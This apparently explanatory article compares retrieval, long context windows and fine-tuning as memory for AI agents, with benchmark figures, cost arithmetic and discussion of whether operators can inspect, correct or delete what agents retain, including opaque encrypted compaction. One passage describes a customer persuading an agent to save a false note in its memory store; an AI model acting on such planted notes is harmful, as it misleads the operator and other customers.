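# Retrieval, long context or fine-tuning: which memory architecture will AI agents use, and what it means for oversight

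## Where an agent's memory can live and what its operator can do with it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a search function, a file editor or a company's order system, to carry out tasks with many steps. Its memory is any information that outlasts one call to the model and can influence a later one. Researchers commonly sort this memory by where it sits. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its context window (the text it can take in at one time) and external stores such as files and databases. The choice among them affects the operator, the company or person that deploys the agent and answers for what it does. The operator is often not the developer that trained the model.

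Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent for customer support. On Monday an account manager tells the agent that the refund limit for one customer, a small hotel, has gone up from $200 to $500. On Friday the hotel asks for a $350 refund. The agent will pay it only if it works from the new limit.

By default, a model does not remember earlier messages. OpenAI's developer page *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so the application has to send the earlier messages again. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, agents that run on its hosted service also start each session with a fresh context and lose whatever state they built up when the session ends. Conversations don't change the model's weights either. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust the weights in large batches before release and then freeze them,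 so praising a chat model's answer does not change the model. There are good reasons to freeze the weights. If a model updated on every piece of feedback, malicious users could steer it, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its original training. A chatbot that seems to remember a returning user is looking up notes in a separate database.

### Writing the fact down and finding it again

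One remedy is to store the new limit outside the model and look it up on Friday. This is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) when a model writes its answer from the search results.

In basic retrieval, the system first splits the operator's documents into chunks. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one will probably appear whole in the next. A second, smaller model then embeds each chunk, which means it turns the text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores the vectors and their text in an index, usually a vector database. All of this can happen before the agent needs the documents.

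On Friday the system embeds the hotel's request in the same way and ranks the stored chunks by how close their vectors are to the request's. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*, which is *a·b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖) and is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. OpenAI gives the example query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing shares no keywords with the query but scores 65% on this measure, while a sentence about eating a moon cake has a 40% overlap in keywords but scores 28%. The system then inserts the top-ranked chunks, ten at most by OpenAI's default, into the prompt beside the hotel's request. The model uses that text to answer, without any change to its weights.

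Retrieval can miss a stored fact. If a chunk reads "the limit is now $500" and the hotel's name is in the previous chunk, a search for the hotel may miss the limit. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, from 2024, illustrates this problem with company accounts and offers a partial fix, in which a model writes a short introduction for each chunk before the system embeds it. This reduced the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 results from 5.7% to 3.7%. Anthropic reduced it to 2.9% by adding an older keyword method, which matches exact strings, such as error codes or account numbers, that embeddings tend not to distinguish well.

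Identifying which note is in force is harder, because last year's note with the $200 limit resembles Friday's request as closely as Monday's note does, and similarity of meaning doesn't show which one applies. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview for teams that build agents, warns that a system can retrieve exactly what it stored and still act on outdated information. Dating the notes helps only partly, since a recent guess should not outrank an older decision that somebody approved.

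An external store can be a folder of text files instead of an index of vectors. In agentic search, the agent opens these files with the same tools it uses for any other file, and decides for itself what to search for and whether to search again. *Build agents that remember your users* (Bhat, 2026) describes a shopping assistant built this way for Anthropic's service. On the first visit, a customer mentioned a medium size, a budget under $200 and a refusal to buy animal leather, and the agent wrote these into a file that it named itself. In a new session, the customer asked only for a work bag. The agent opened the file first and then suggested vegan leather bags under $200. The support agent would work the same way, with only the content of the note changed.

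### Keeping the fact in the context window

The operator could instead keep Monday's conversation in the model's context window all week. The window holds the standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and tool results the application has added, and the reply the model is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* guide calls it a "working memory" and notes that it fills steadily because every turn stays in it. The application resends all of it at each turn. Current flagship Claude models take up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

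A week of one hotel's messages would fit easily, but a week of messages from every customer might not. Even if they fit, the operator pays to process all of them for each question. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) compares how much memory text an agent must process per query. If the agent appends every lesson to its context, the amount grows in proportion to the number of lessons, O(*N*). If it retrieves a bounded selection, the amount stays constant, O(1), however large the store becomes. Models also do not use every part of a long window equally well.

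The window clears when the session ends, unless the operator has saved the conversation and loads it again. Some chat products drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive. Others use compaction. As Anthropic describes it, when the window is nearly full, the application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise the conversation so far, replaces the conversation with the summary, and then passes on the held message. If the conversation is compacted before Friday, the agent will still have the hotel's $500 in its window only if the summary includes it. AAIF warns that a mistaken conclusion can survive compaction after the material that would have exposed it is gone.

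Even if a transcript avoids all of these problems, the old limit may have come up earlier in the same conversation. Both figures are then in the context window, and the model has to work out which one applies.

### Training the fact into the weights

The remaining possibility is to change the model itself. The operator prepares examples, such as the question "What is the hotel's refund limit?" with the answer "$500", and trains the model further on them; this is fine-tuning. For each example the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. In the standard form,

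L(θ) = −Σ log p(correct token | preceding text, θ),

where θ stands for all the weights that the training may change. The program then calculates the gradient of this loss, which shows for every weight how the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly, and it shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The step size η is typically well below a thousandth. After enough steps, the model is likely to answer the question with "$500" without a note in the prompt or anything to look up.

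The weights that contribute to the model's answers about the hotel also contribute to its answers about other customers, tax law and French grammar, so a training step that improves one answer can make others worse. When new training overwrites the weights that held earlier abilities, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large language models.

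O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured the effect in a setting close to the support agent's. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asked it about the first nineteen. When the training data for each fact was one statement repeated in two formats, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. When they instead put each fact into the prompt of the original model, without this training, it answered 91% correctly, though under more lenient grading.

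In the repeated-statement runs, when the model could no longer use a fact at all, about two thirds of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it was trained on later. For the wholesaler, that would mean quoting Monday's customer the limit set for Thursday's customer. After twenty writes, even with varied examples, accuracy on a small set of unrelated questions also fell from 81% to 62%.

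These models are small, and most of the invented facts contradict what the models had already learned, which makes them harder to train in than an ordinary refund limit might be. However, a new limit that replaces one already in the weights is the same kind of contradiction. O'Neill and colleagues also found that a model can fail every question about a fact and still retain a measurable trace of it. For facts the model could no longer use, the statement of the fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training.

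An operator that rents a closed model can fine-tune it only if the developer offers training. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, even active existing customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027. Operators of open models can train them as they like, and they can limit the risk by training an adapter, a small set of added weights that they can later remove.

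### Reading, correcting, deleting and undoing

Suppose the account manager made a mistake on Monday and the limit never changed. The operator may now want to do four things with the agent's memory, each with different requirements.

Reading a memory means seeing what the agent has retained, in a form a person can understand, without relying on the agent's own account. Correcting it means replacing the wrong content so that the agent acts on the right content from then on. Deleting it means removing the information so that neither the agent nor anyone with access to the system can recover it. Undoing a change means restoring the memory's earlier state, which requires a record of that state. An operator who knows that a $500 entry is wrong but has no record of the old figure can delete the entry but cannot undo the change.

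Anthropic's hosted memory stores, for example, hold plain text documents that the operator can open, edit or delete. Each change saves a version that nobody can edit afterwards, so the operator can restore earlier text by fetching an old version and writing it back. Anthropic keeps old versions for 30 days, and keeps recent versions of documents still in use for longer. Deleting a document leaves its past versions in place, so an operator who must remove a customer's personal data has to delete the document and then redact those versions too.

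AAIF notes that deleting a conversation does not fully remove its contents if they remain in a summary, a customer profile or a cache. Even in a simple vector store, search results may briefly include text from a removed file, according to OpenAI.

*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, describes external memory as explicit, inspectable and updatable, and memory inside the model as harder to inspect and edit. But an operator under commercial pressure will choose largely on cost and success rate. It is an open question whether the architecture that does best on those measures will also let the operator read, correct and delete what the agent remembers, and undo changes to it. The answer may change as methods improve.

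### Combinations, and two meanings of "continual learning"

An agent can combine these options. The support agent could keep the hotel's limit in a file, the current conversation in its context window and its general way of handling complaints in its weights. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) argues for this kind of division, in which an agent learns quickly through text and its weights are updated infrequently.

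Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues tested such a combination in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026). They ran a 9-billion-weight model through 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time with no memory and 49.4% with the best variant that put records of its earlier attempts in its context. Also training an adapter on those attempts raised this to 51.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the text records, but the small further gain in the average partly hides a benefit of training. With the records alone, the agent looked up less but often skipped inspecting and checking the task at hand, and training helped to restore those checks. A support agent with the same habit might recall the hotel's limit correctly and pay out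 without opening the order.

Both kinds of change are called "continual learning", which causes confusion. Some authors use the term for changes to stored text. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights stored verdicts and corrections from its work in an external memory. With Mistral Large as the model, its success rate was 2.6 times that of a fixed retrieval system. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can learn through its memory while the model stays unchanged. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* uses "continuous learning" to describe a memory stored as a folder of files.

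Others reserve the term for changes to the weights. Transformer treats learning as a change in the weights, so by that standard an agent that only keeps notes has not learned anything. Google's "sleep" method fits this narrower sense because it moves what a model picked up during use into its long-term weights in a scheduled offline phase. Google Research described the method in October 2026, and Search Engine Journal then covered it in *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. The broad sense, which covers any lasting change that an agent takes from experience in deployment, is more useful, and the narrower case can be called "weight update in deployment".

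Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* points out that developers evaluate a model before release assuming that its weights will not change afterwards. An agent that learns through text still runs on the tested weights, although its notes can change what it does. If an agent's weights change during deployment, the earlier test results describe a different model from the one it now runs on.

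## Million-token context windows as a replacement for retrieval

In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that could take in up to a million tokens. OpenAI's largest window was then 128,000 tokens and Anthropic's was 200,000. In one of Google's tests, the model had to find a sentence hidden in a very long text, and it succeeded about 99% of the time even at a million tokens. Retrieval had always been partly a way around small windows, so many developers concluded that it was no longer needed. On this view, the wholesaler would need no index or customer notes. It would load every message about the hotel and let the model find the $500.

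Comparisons published that year partly supported this view. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (July 2024), Zhuowan Li and colleagues tested models on questions about long documents, supplying either the whole text or only retrieved chunks. The whole text gave better answers on average when it fitted in the window. But the two methods gave the same answer to more than 60% of the questions, and retrieval was far cheaper. Li and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid in which the model first receives the retrieved chunks and gets the full text only if it judges them insufficient to answer the question. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, this cut the cost by about 65% and kept most of the accuracy.

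Other researchers found that models used long windows unevenly. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) cites three papers from 2024. One found that performance often drops when the relevant passage sits in the middle of a long text, another that the length a model can use effectively is well below the advertised one, and a third that extra text can impair reasoning. Developers have since replaced all the models involved. Google continued to pursue long context, and its *Gemini 2.5* (2025) presents it as a basis for new kinds of agents, with up to three hours of video in one prompt.

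### Window sizes and scores in late 2026

The leading models' context windows are still about the size Google announced in 2024. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) each list a million. How well models use the window has changed more than its size.

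OpenAI measures this with a test called MRCR. The model receives a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject, and must reproduce the reply to one of them, say the third. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the company's previous model scored 73.8% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens. Astra scored 96.3% on conversations of that length and 100% on those half as long. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in a piece also titled *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI might have overcome one of the persistent problems of long context.

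MRCR tests whether a model can find a passage and copy it. In GraphWalks, the prompt is filled with a list of connections between points in a network, and the model has to combine many entries to find which points are a given number of steps from a starting point. Agentpedia reproduces results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on prompts of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on prompts of a million. The older Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On an easier version, where the model only has to find the points that lead directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

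For the support agent, then, looking up the hotel's limit in a very long history is now a nearly solved task. Working out which customers have exceeded their limits this year, accounting for every mid-year change, is more like GraphWalks, where the best published scores still fall as the context gets longer.

### What a long context costs

Long prompts take a lot of computation because of how attention works. In each layer of a standard transformer, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Attention compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then mixes their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. For *n* tokens, this takes about *n*²/2 comparisons in every layer and every attention head (one of several sets of comparisons run in parallel). A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million comparisons per head and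 layer. A prompt of a million tokens is 100 times as long but needs about 500 billion, which is 10,000 times as many. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to length, and many newer models reduce the attention computation by restricting some layers to nearby tokens.

The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* traces "context rot", the loss of accuracy as a window fills, to the same design. The link is plausible because a token's attention weights add up to one, so attention to irrelevant text leaves less for the relevant passage. Astra's scores suggest that training can counteract much of this loss. In Anthropic's internal tests from 2025, removing old material from the context improved an agent's performance on search tasks by 29%, so a long history was hurting performance at that time.

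A long context also takes up memory on the chips. To avoid computing the keys and values of earlier tokens again for each new word, the system stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, which are the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each token needs one key and one value in every head of every layer:

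2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB.

A million tokens then take up about 328 GB. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the cache for a single conversation of that length would need five of them, before counting the model itself. The system must also read this cache for every token of the answer. A retrieval system might instead insert ten chunks of 800 tokens, which take up 2.6 GB. These figures assume a design in which eight query heads share each key-value head. Without the sharing, a million tokens would need 2.6 terabytes.

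Providers lower the price of repeated text through prompt caching. They keep the KV cache of a recent prompt for a while, and if the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, they load the stored keys and values instead of computing them again. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists prices per million tokens of $10 for ordinary input, $12.50 for input written to the cache and $1 for input read from it. If the wholesaler's history with one customer runs to 200,000 tokens, the first question costs $2.50 in input and each later one $0.20, against $2 without caching. The 8,000 tokens of retrieved chunks would cost $0.08 per question at the full price. After the first question, caching therefore reduces the input cost of using the whole history from 25 times that of retrieval to 2.5 times.

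The discount depends on when the questions arrive, because providers typically discard a cached prompt after minutes or hours. If the hotel writes on Monday and again on Friday, the operator pays full price on Friday.

It also requires the beginning of the history to stay unchanged, which affects oversight. Suppose the operator finds the mistaken $500 near the start and changes it to $200. The keys and values of all the later text depended on the old figure, so the provider has to recompute them and charges for it. Adding a correction at the end is cheaper but leaves both figures in the window.

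### Accuracy and cost against a store of extracted facts

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, who work at the company Bricks Technology, compared the full history with a common kind of external memory. They built the memory with Mem0, an open-source framework. A small model, GPT-5-nano, went through each conversation in segments of ten messages and wrote down separate facts. GPT-5-mini then answered each question from the 20 facts that a vector search ranked closest. In the other condition, GPT-5-mini received the entire conversation. They also gave the entire conversation to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. The percentages of correct answers on three sets of test conversations were:

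| Test | Average length in tokens | Extracted facts, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 16,000 | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| PersonaMem v2 | 23,000 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |
| LongMemEval | 101,600 | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |

When the same model answered, it scored higher with the full history than with notes in every comparison, by about 35 percentage points on LoCoMo and 33 on LongMemEval. The gap was smallest on PersonaMem v2, which tests recall of stable traits and preferences that tend to fit in a short note. However, the usefulness of a long window depends on the model reading it. On the longest conversations, GPT-OSS-120B with the full history did no better than GPT-5-mini with a handful of notes.

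Most of the loss seems to have happened during note-taking, when the extraction step reduced conversations of about 101,600 tokens to about 2,900. In one case, a user had visited two museums a week apart, but the store recorded only the user's interest in art-themed day trips, so the system answered that zero days had passed between the visits. In another, the user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the store still listed two.

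An earlier comparison supports this reading. Terranova, Ross and Birch (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering*, also used LoCoMo, but their basic retrieval system searched the original messages instead of extracted facts. With GPT-4o mini, retrieval used 649 tokens per question, compared with 23,132 for the full history. Its answers overlapped with the correct ones slightly less on simple questions (30.0 against 31.8 on a scale of 100) but much more on questions that combine several messages (31.8 against 19.9). When the conversation did not contain the answer, the model's response indicated this 84% of the time with retrieved messages and 53% with the full history. In every category, however, a small Llama model did better with the full history, while a small Qwen model did worse. All three models are now old. Still, an operator who stores and searches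 the original messages avoids the losses that extraction caused in the Mem0 system.

On cost, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compare two formulas. The memory system pays once to extract the facts and then a small amount for each of *N* questions. The full history pays the full price for the first question and the cached price for the rest:

C(memory) = C(write) + *N* × C(read)

C(full history) = C(first) + (*N* − 1) × C(cached)

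For a conversation of about 101,600 tokens, the memory system cost about 4.4 cents for extraction and 0.13 cents per question. Sending the full history cost 2.65 cents for the first question and about 0.36 cents for each one after that. The memory system becomes cheaper overall at the tenth question. After twenty questions it has cost 7.0 cents, 26% less than the 9.5 cents for the full history. The break-even point changes only a little with conversation length, from 13 questions at 30,000 tokens to 9 at 500,000.

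This calculation assumes that the provider still has the history cached for every question after the first. That assumption fails when a support customer returns days later. Without caching, at the same prices, two questions cost 5.3 cents with the full history and 4.6 cents with the memory system, so the break-even point falls from the tenth question to the second.

Even so, the saving after twenty questions is two and a half cents, less than one wrongly refused refund would cost the wholesaler, and the answers are right 49% of the time instead of 82%. The saving grows with the price of the model, and GPT-6 Astra's input price is about forty times that of GPT-5-mini, so an operator with many customers and an expensive model has a stronger reason to keep the context short. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit also warn that their results apply to simple extracted facts and not to external memory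 in general. They loaded each conversation into memory once, before asking any questions, whereas a working agent's memory changes as it works. GPT-5-mini also graded the answers, including its own.

The plain approach of keeping everything in the context also came out ahead on Continual Learning Bench, a test of how agents improve over a series of tasks.

### Constraints that are in the history but no longer followed

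Answering a question about a long history is easier than acting on that history for hours. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe agents that note a requirement early in a task and break it later while fixing an unrelated bug, or that see a command fail and soon try almost the same one again. The researchers call this behavioral state decay. The information may still be in the agent's window, but it no longer affects what the agent does. For example, a support agent might read the hotel's refund limit at the start of a dispute about a late delivery, go through six orders and a courier's records, and approve a refund forty steps later without applying the limit.

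Their remedy is a second model, the memory agent, which monitors the working agent. At each step it receives the task description, the last eight messages and a memory bank that it maintains. The bank has one section for stable facts, such as requirements and file paths, and another for what the working agent has tried and the results. There is also a status note that the working agent is never shown. The memory agent first updates the bank, using a few fixed commands to save or delete entries. It then decides whether to add a short reminder to the working agent's next call. The reminder applies to that call only.

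With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The gains were smaller when Opus 4.6 did the work itself. Its score rose from 43.5% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench and from 66.2% to 68.7% on τ²-Bench. Its Terminal-Bench gain is two more tasks out of 85, with one attempt at each, which could easily be chance.

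In one of the airline conversations, for example, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the booking system listed a regular member. Without the memory agent, the agent paid compensation based on the customer's claim. In the other run, the memory agent reminded it to rely on the verified record. That record was already in the agent's history in both runs.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from memory. Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which Opus 4.6 gave advice at each step without keeping a memory bank. It reached 60.8% on τ²-Bench, as did Mem0, the retrieval system that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit had tested. The full design reached 61.2% in this set of runs. Its lead is larger if the three companies count equally despite their different numbers of tasks (64.3%, against 61.0% for advice alone and 62.1% for Mem0). A good part of Sonnet's gain may therefore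 come from the advice of a stronger model, which requires an extra call to that model at every step. A cheaper memory agent, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, made a working agent slightly worse before it was trained and helped only afterwards.

In the ablation most relevant to long context, the working agent saw the entire memory bank at every step. It reached 58.6%, better than no memory but worse than selected reminders. Having the right facts in the window was not enough, even in a tidy list. However, Wu and colleagues do not report how often a forgotten fact was still in the window, and newer models may have less of this problem. OpenAI admits that its earlier models sometimes lost track of a user's original request or earlier constraints when new instructions arrived. It describes Astra as better at keeping them but gives no figure. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent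 as a memory coach* mentions several other projects working on the same problem and notes that the industry has no standard approach.

The memory bank is itself a small external memory, and an operator could open and check its short entries, which are in ordinary language. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, argues more broadly against relying on ever-growing contexts and expects learning to move into the model's weights.

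### From a full transcript to a compacted one

While everything stays in the window, the operator has a complete, unsummarised record of the messages, documents and tool results the agent works from. But at 250 words a minute, a person would need more than forty hours to read a million tokens. The operator can search for the hotel's name, but that will not show which of several figures the agent is relying on.

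Most long-running agents don't keep their full history in context. Navid (2025), in *Automatic context compaction*, built a demonstration agent for Anthropic that works through five customer-support tickets. The agent called the model 17 times, and the last call contained only 10,642 input tokens. Because every call repeats the earlier history, the calls totaled 109,269 input tokens. Navid then ran the agent with compaction at a deliberately low threshold, which produced two summaries.

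Both summaries are plain text, so they can be compared to see what was lost. The first records the tracking number that one customer reported as invalid and the names of the two products in another customer's mixed-up order. The second, written two tickets later, leaves out these details and keeps only the nature of each complaint. This is harmless for closed tickets, but if either customer writes again, the agent will have to look the details up.

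The provider determines whether an operator can make this kind of comparison. Anthropic's *Compaction* guide describes a service that summarizes the conversation at 150,000 tokens by default and returns the summary as readable text. The operator can replace the instructions for the summary, for instance to require it to include every refund limit and its date. The operator can also pause the agent after the summary and put selected messages back. Anthropic ignores everything before the summary in later requests, but the operator can keep its own copy of the full conversation.

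According to OpenAI's guide to compaction, which has examples for GPT-6.2 Astra, its system instead returns an encrypted item that carries the important state and reasoning forward and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The sample response in OpenAI's API reference consists of one legible user message followed by a string of encrypted characters. According to an earlier version of the documentation, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the system keeps all user messages word for word and replaces the model's replies, tool calls and tool results with the encrypted item. The current guide says only that the new window can include some earlier items. OpenAI has also deprecated the option to give instructions for compaction, and its reference page warns that using them with models from version 6.2 onward can cause later reasoning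 to drop out.

For the wholesaler, it matters how the limit reached the agent. If the account manager typed the limit in a message, it may still be readable after compaction, but if the agent looked it up in the order system, it was a tool result and may remain only inside the encrypted item in the new window. The operator can keep a record of everything the agent saw before compaction, but it cannot check what the agent still has afterward.

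An operator can avoid this by having a model write an ordinary summary instead of using the provider's service. Inspect, a model-testing framework from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers both methods. Its documentation describes the output of the providers' own services, including Anthropic's, as a "provider-specific representation" that saves many tokens.

Readable memory may perform worse. Willison reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the benchmark's standard setup. With OpenAI's setup, which preserves the model's opaque reasoning between requests and compacts long histories, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. The two runs do not show that an encrypted summary works better than a readable one, because nobody tested a readable one and the preserved reasoning may explain the whole difference. But an operator who compares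 the two setups on score and cost will choose the opaque one.

Clearing old material from the context can also make operators lose track of what the model saw. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option that clears old tool results from the history just before it reaches the model. The operator's log will still contain those results, so it won't show what the model received unless it also records each deletion.

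OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. With Astra, it introduced an alternative in Codex, its coding agent. The model keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search its earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from the notes. *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, another forum thread, says that users at first had to switch the feature on. OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. So the company with a near-perfect score at a million tokens has given its agent searchable external memory, which is retrieval applied to the agent's own past. Operators may find the notes no easier to work with than the encrypted summaries. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.153.0*, reports that the notes' format is internal to OpenAI and undocumented, and advises developers not to build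 tools that read or edit them.

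## Anthropic's Claude agents: from a vector index to text files

Anthropic's agents also keep notes outside the context window, but as text files that an operator can open in any editor. The company came to this design partly through its coding agent, Claude Code. Early versions embedded the user's code in a vector index and searched that. Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, has said that agentic search replaced the index because the agent performed better when it searched the files itself, and because the index went stale and complicated permissions.

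Staleness is a bigger problem for code than for most documents because the agent keeps changing the files it searches. If it renames a function, a search of the index can return the old code until the system embeds the file again. Permissions are difficult because an index is in effect a second copy of the code, and whoever runs it has to protect that copy and track who may see which parts. A text search reads the current files with the access rights of the user who started the agent.

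The basic tool is grep, a program from the 1970s that prints every line containing a given pattern. A developer at the wholesaler, for example, might ask Claude Code why the order system refused a $350 refund. The agent could start by searching the code for "refund_limit", which returns the matching lines and the files they are in. One of those lines might call a function named customer_allowance. The agent would then search for that name, open the file that defines it, and find that the function reads its figures from a table that nobody has updated for a year. Basic vector retrieval would have run one search, for text similar to the developer's question, and might have missed the table. Agentic search needs more calls to the model, and each search's results take up room in the context window.

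### Text search against vector search

Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with vector search on 116 questions from LongMemEval, one of the sets of test conversations that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit had used. The agent could choose and repeat its searches in both conditions, so the study compares two tools for agentic search and does not test a fixed retrieval pipeline. Sen and colleagues ran five models in several harnesses, the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools. They used a custom harness called Chronos and the developers' own coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI).

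In the first experiment, grep scored higher in all ten combinations of model and harness when the results went straight into the context window. Its lead ranged from two questions out of 116, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, to 23 percentage points. Sen and colleagues suggest that grep did well because the answers often depend on exact dates, amounts and names. Grep finds these reliably if the agent guesses a word that appears in the text.

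Their second experiment makes the result much less clear. It varied the number of irrelevant conversations in the store, from a handful up to the full history of 39 to 66 sessions. At the full history, the setup was nominally the same as in the first experiment, but the percentages of correct answers were often very different:

| Model | Harness | First experiment, grep | First experiment, vector | Second experiment, grep | Second experiment, vector |
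|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chronos | 93.1 | 83.6 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 76.7 | 75.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chronos | 83.6 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 55.2 | 44.0 | 81.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Chronos | 89.7 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chronos | 91.4 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 81.9 | 75.0 | 78.5 | 89.7 |
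| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Chronos | 86.2 | 62.9 | 89.2 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini CLI | 87.1 | 67.2 | 70.7 | 74.1 |

Vector search leads in five of these nine pairs in the second experiment. With Haiku in Claude Code, the grep score rose by 27 points between the two experiments. That is far too much to be chance on 116 questions, so something besides the search method must have changed. The Chronos harness gives the agent 15 vector search results before it begins its own searches, apparently even in the grep condition, so its high grep scores may be partly due to the vector index.

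Performance also depended on how search results reached the model. When the search tool wrote its results to a file that the agent had to open, GPT-5.4 in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2% with grep, and vector search led in half of the ten combinations. Adding irrelevant conversations did little harm to either method. For searching conversations, neither method is reliably better, and the harness matters at least as much as the choice between them. When the two perform equally well, grep is still the better choice for many operators because it needs no embedding model and no index to maintain.

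Searching with grep can use a lot of tokens, however. *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark for retrieving memories, includes a test in which an agent searched LoCoMo conversations with grep. The agent ranked the relevant messages better than an embedding model with a reranker (a second model that re-sorts the results), by 5.0 points out of 100 on simple questions and 7.7 on questions that combine several messages. But the agent ran on a much larger model and used an average of 80,300 tokens for a simple question and 208,600 for a combined one. An average LoCoMo conversation has only about 16,000 tokens, so reading all of a single conversation that long would take fewer tokens.

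None of these tests involved code, and Sen and colleagues say vector search may do better there. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that searching by meaning improves its agent's work, especially in large codebases. This is plausible. In a small project, the agent can look through the file names. In a project with thousands of files, the code that caps refunds may use the name "goodwill", so a search for "refund" misses it and returns hundreds of irrelevant lines. Cursor's agent also has text search, so this result supports using both tools but doesn't show that an index can replace grep.

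An agent's notes are easier to search than a large codebase. There is usually far less text, and the agent searching the notes runs on the same model as the agent that wrote them, or a similar one, so it has a good chance of guessing the words they use.

### CLAUDE.md, the memory tool and memory stores

Claude Code's original memory is a file called CLAUDE.md. The user writes instructions in it, such as how to run the project's tests, and Claude Code loads the file at the start of every session. In a May 2026 talk, Mahes, a product manager at Anthropic, described how the company moved from this to a memory tool and then to a file system. The memory tool, released in September 2025, let the agent create and edit memory files itself, while the developer's application stored them. In April 2026 Anthropic added the file-based memory stores described earlier to Managed Agents, its hosted service.

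The operator decides what each agent may do with a store. Anthropic gives the example of a company-wide store that agents can only read, and stores for individual users that they can also write to. The wholesaler could put its refund policy in a read-only store and keep one writable store per customer. If a customer then convinced the agent that the policy had changed, the agent might save a false note in that customer's store, but it could not rewrite the policy for everyone else.

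Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* reports that every write appears as an event in the log of the session that made it. Anthropic's audit log also shows which agent and session a memory came from. If the hotel's $500 limit turns out to be wrong, the operator can trace it to Monday's session and read what the account manager typed. The operator can also restore a previous version, within the limits on version history described earlier.

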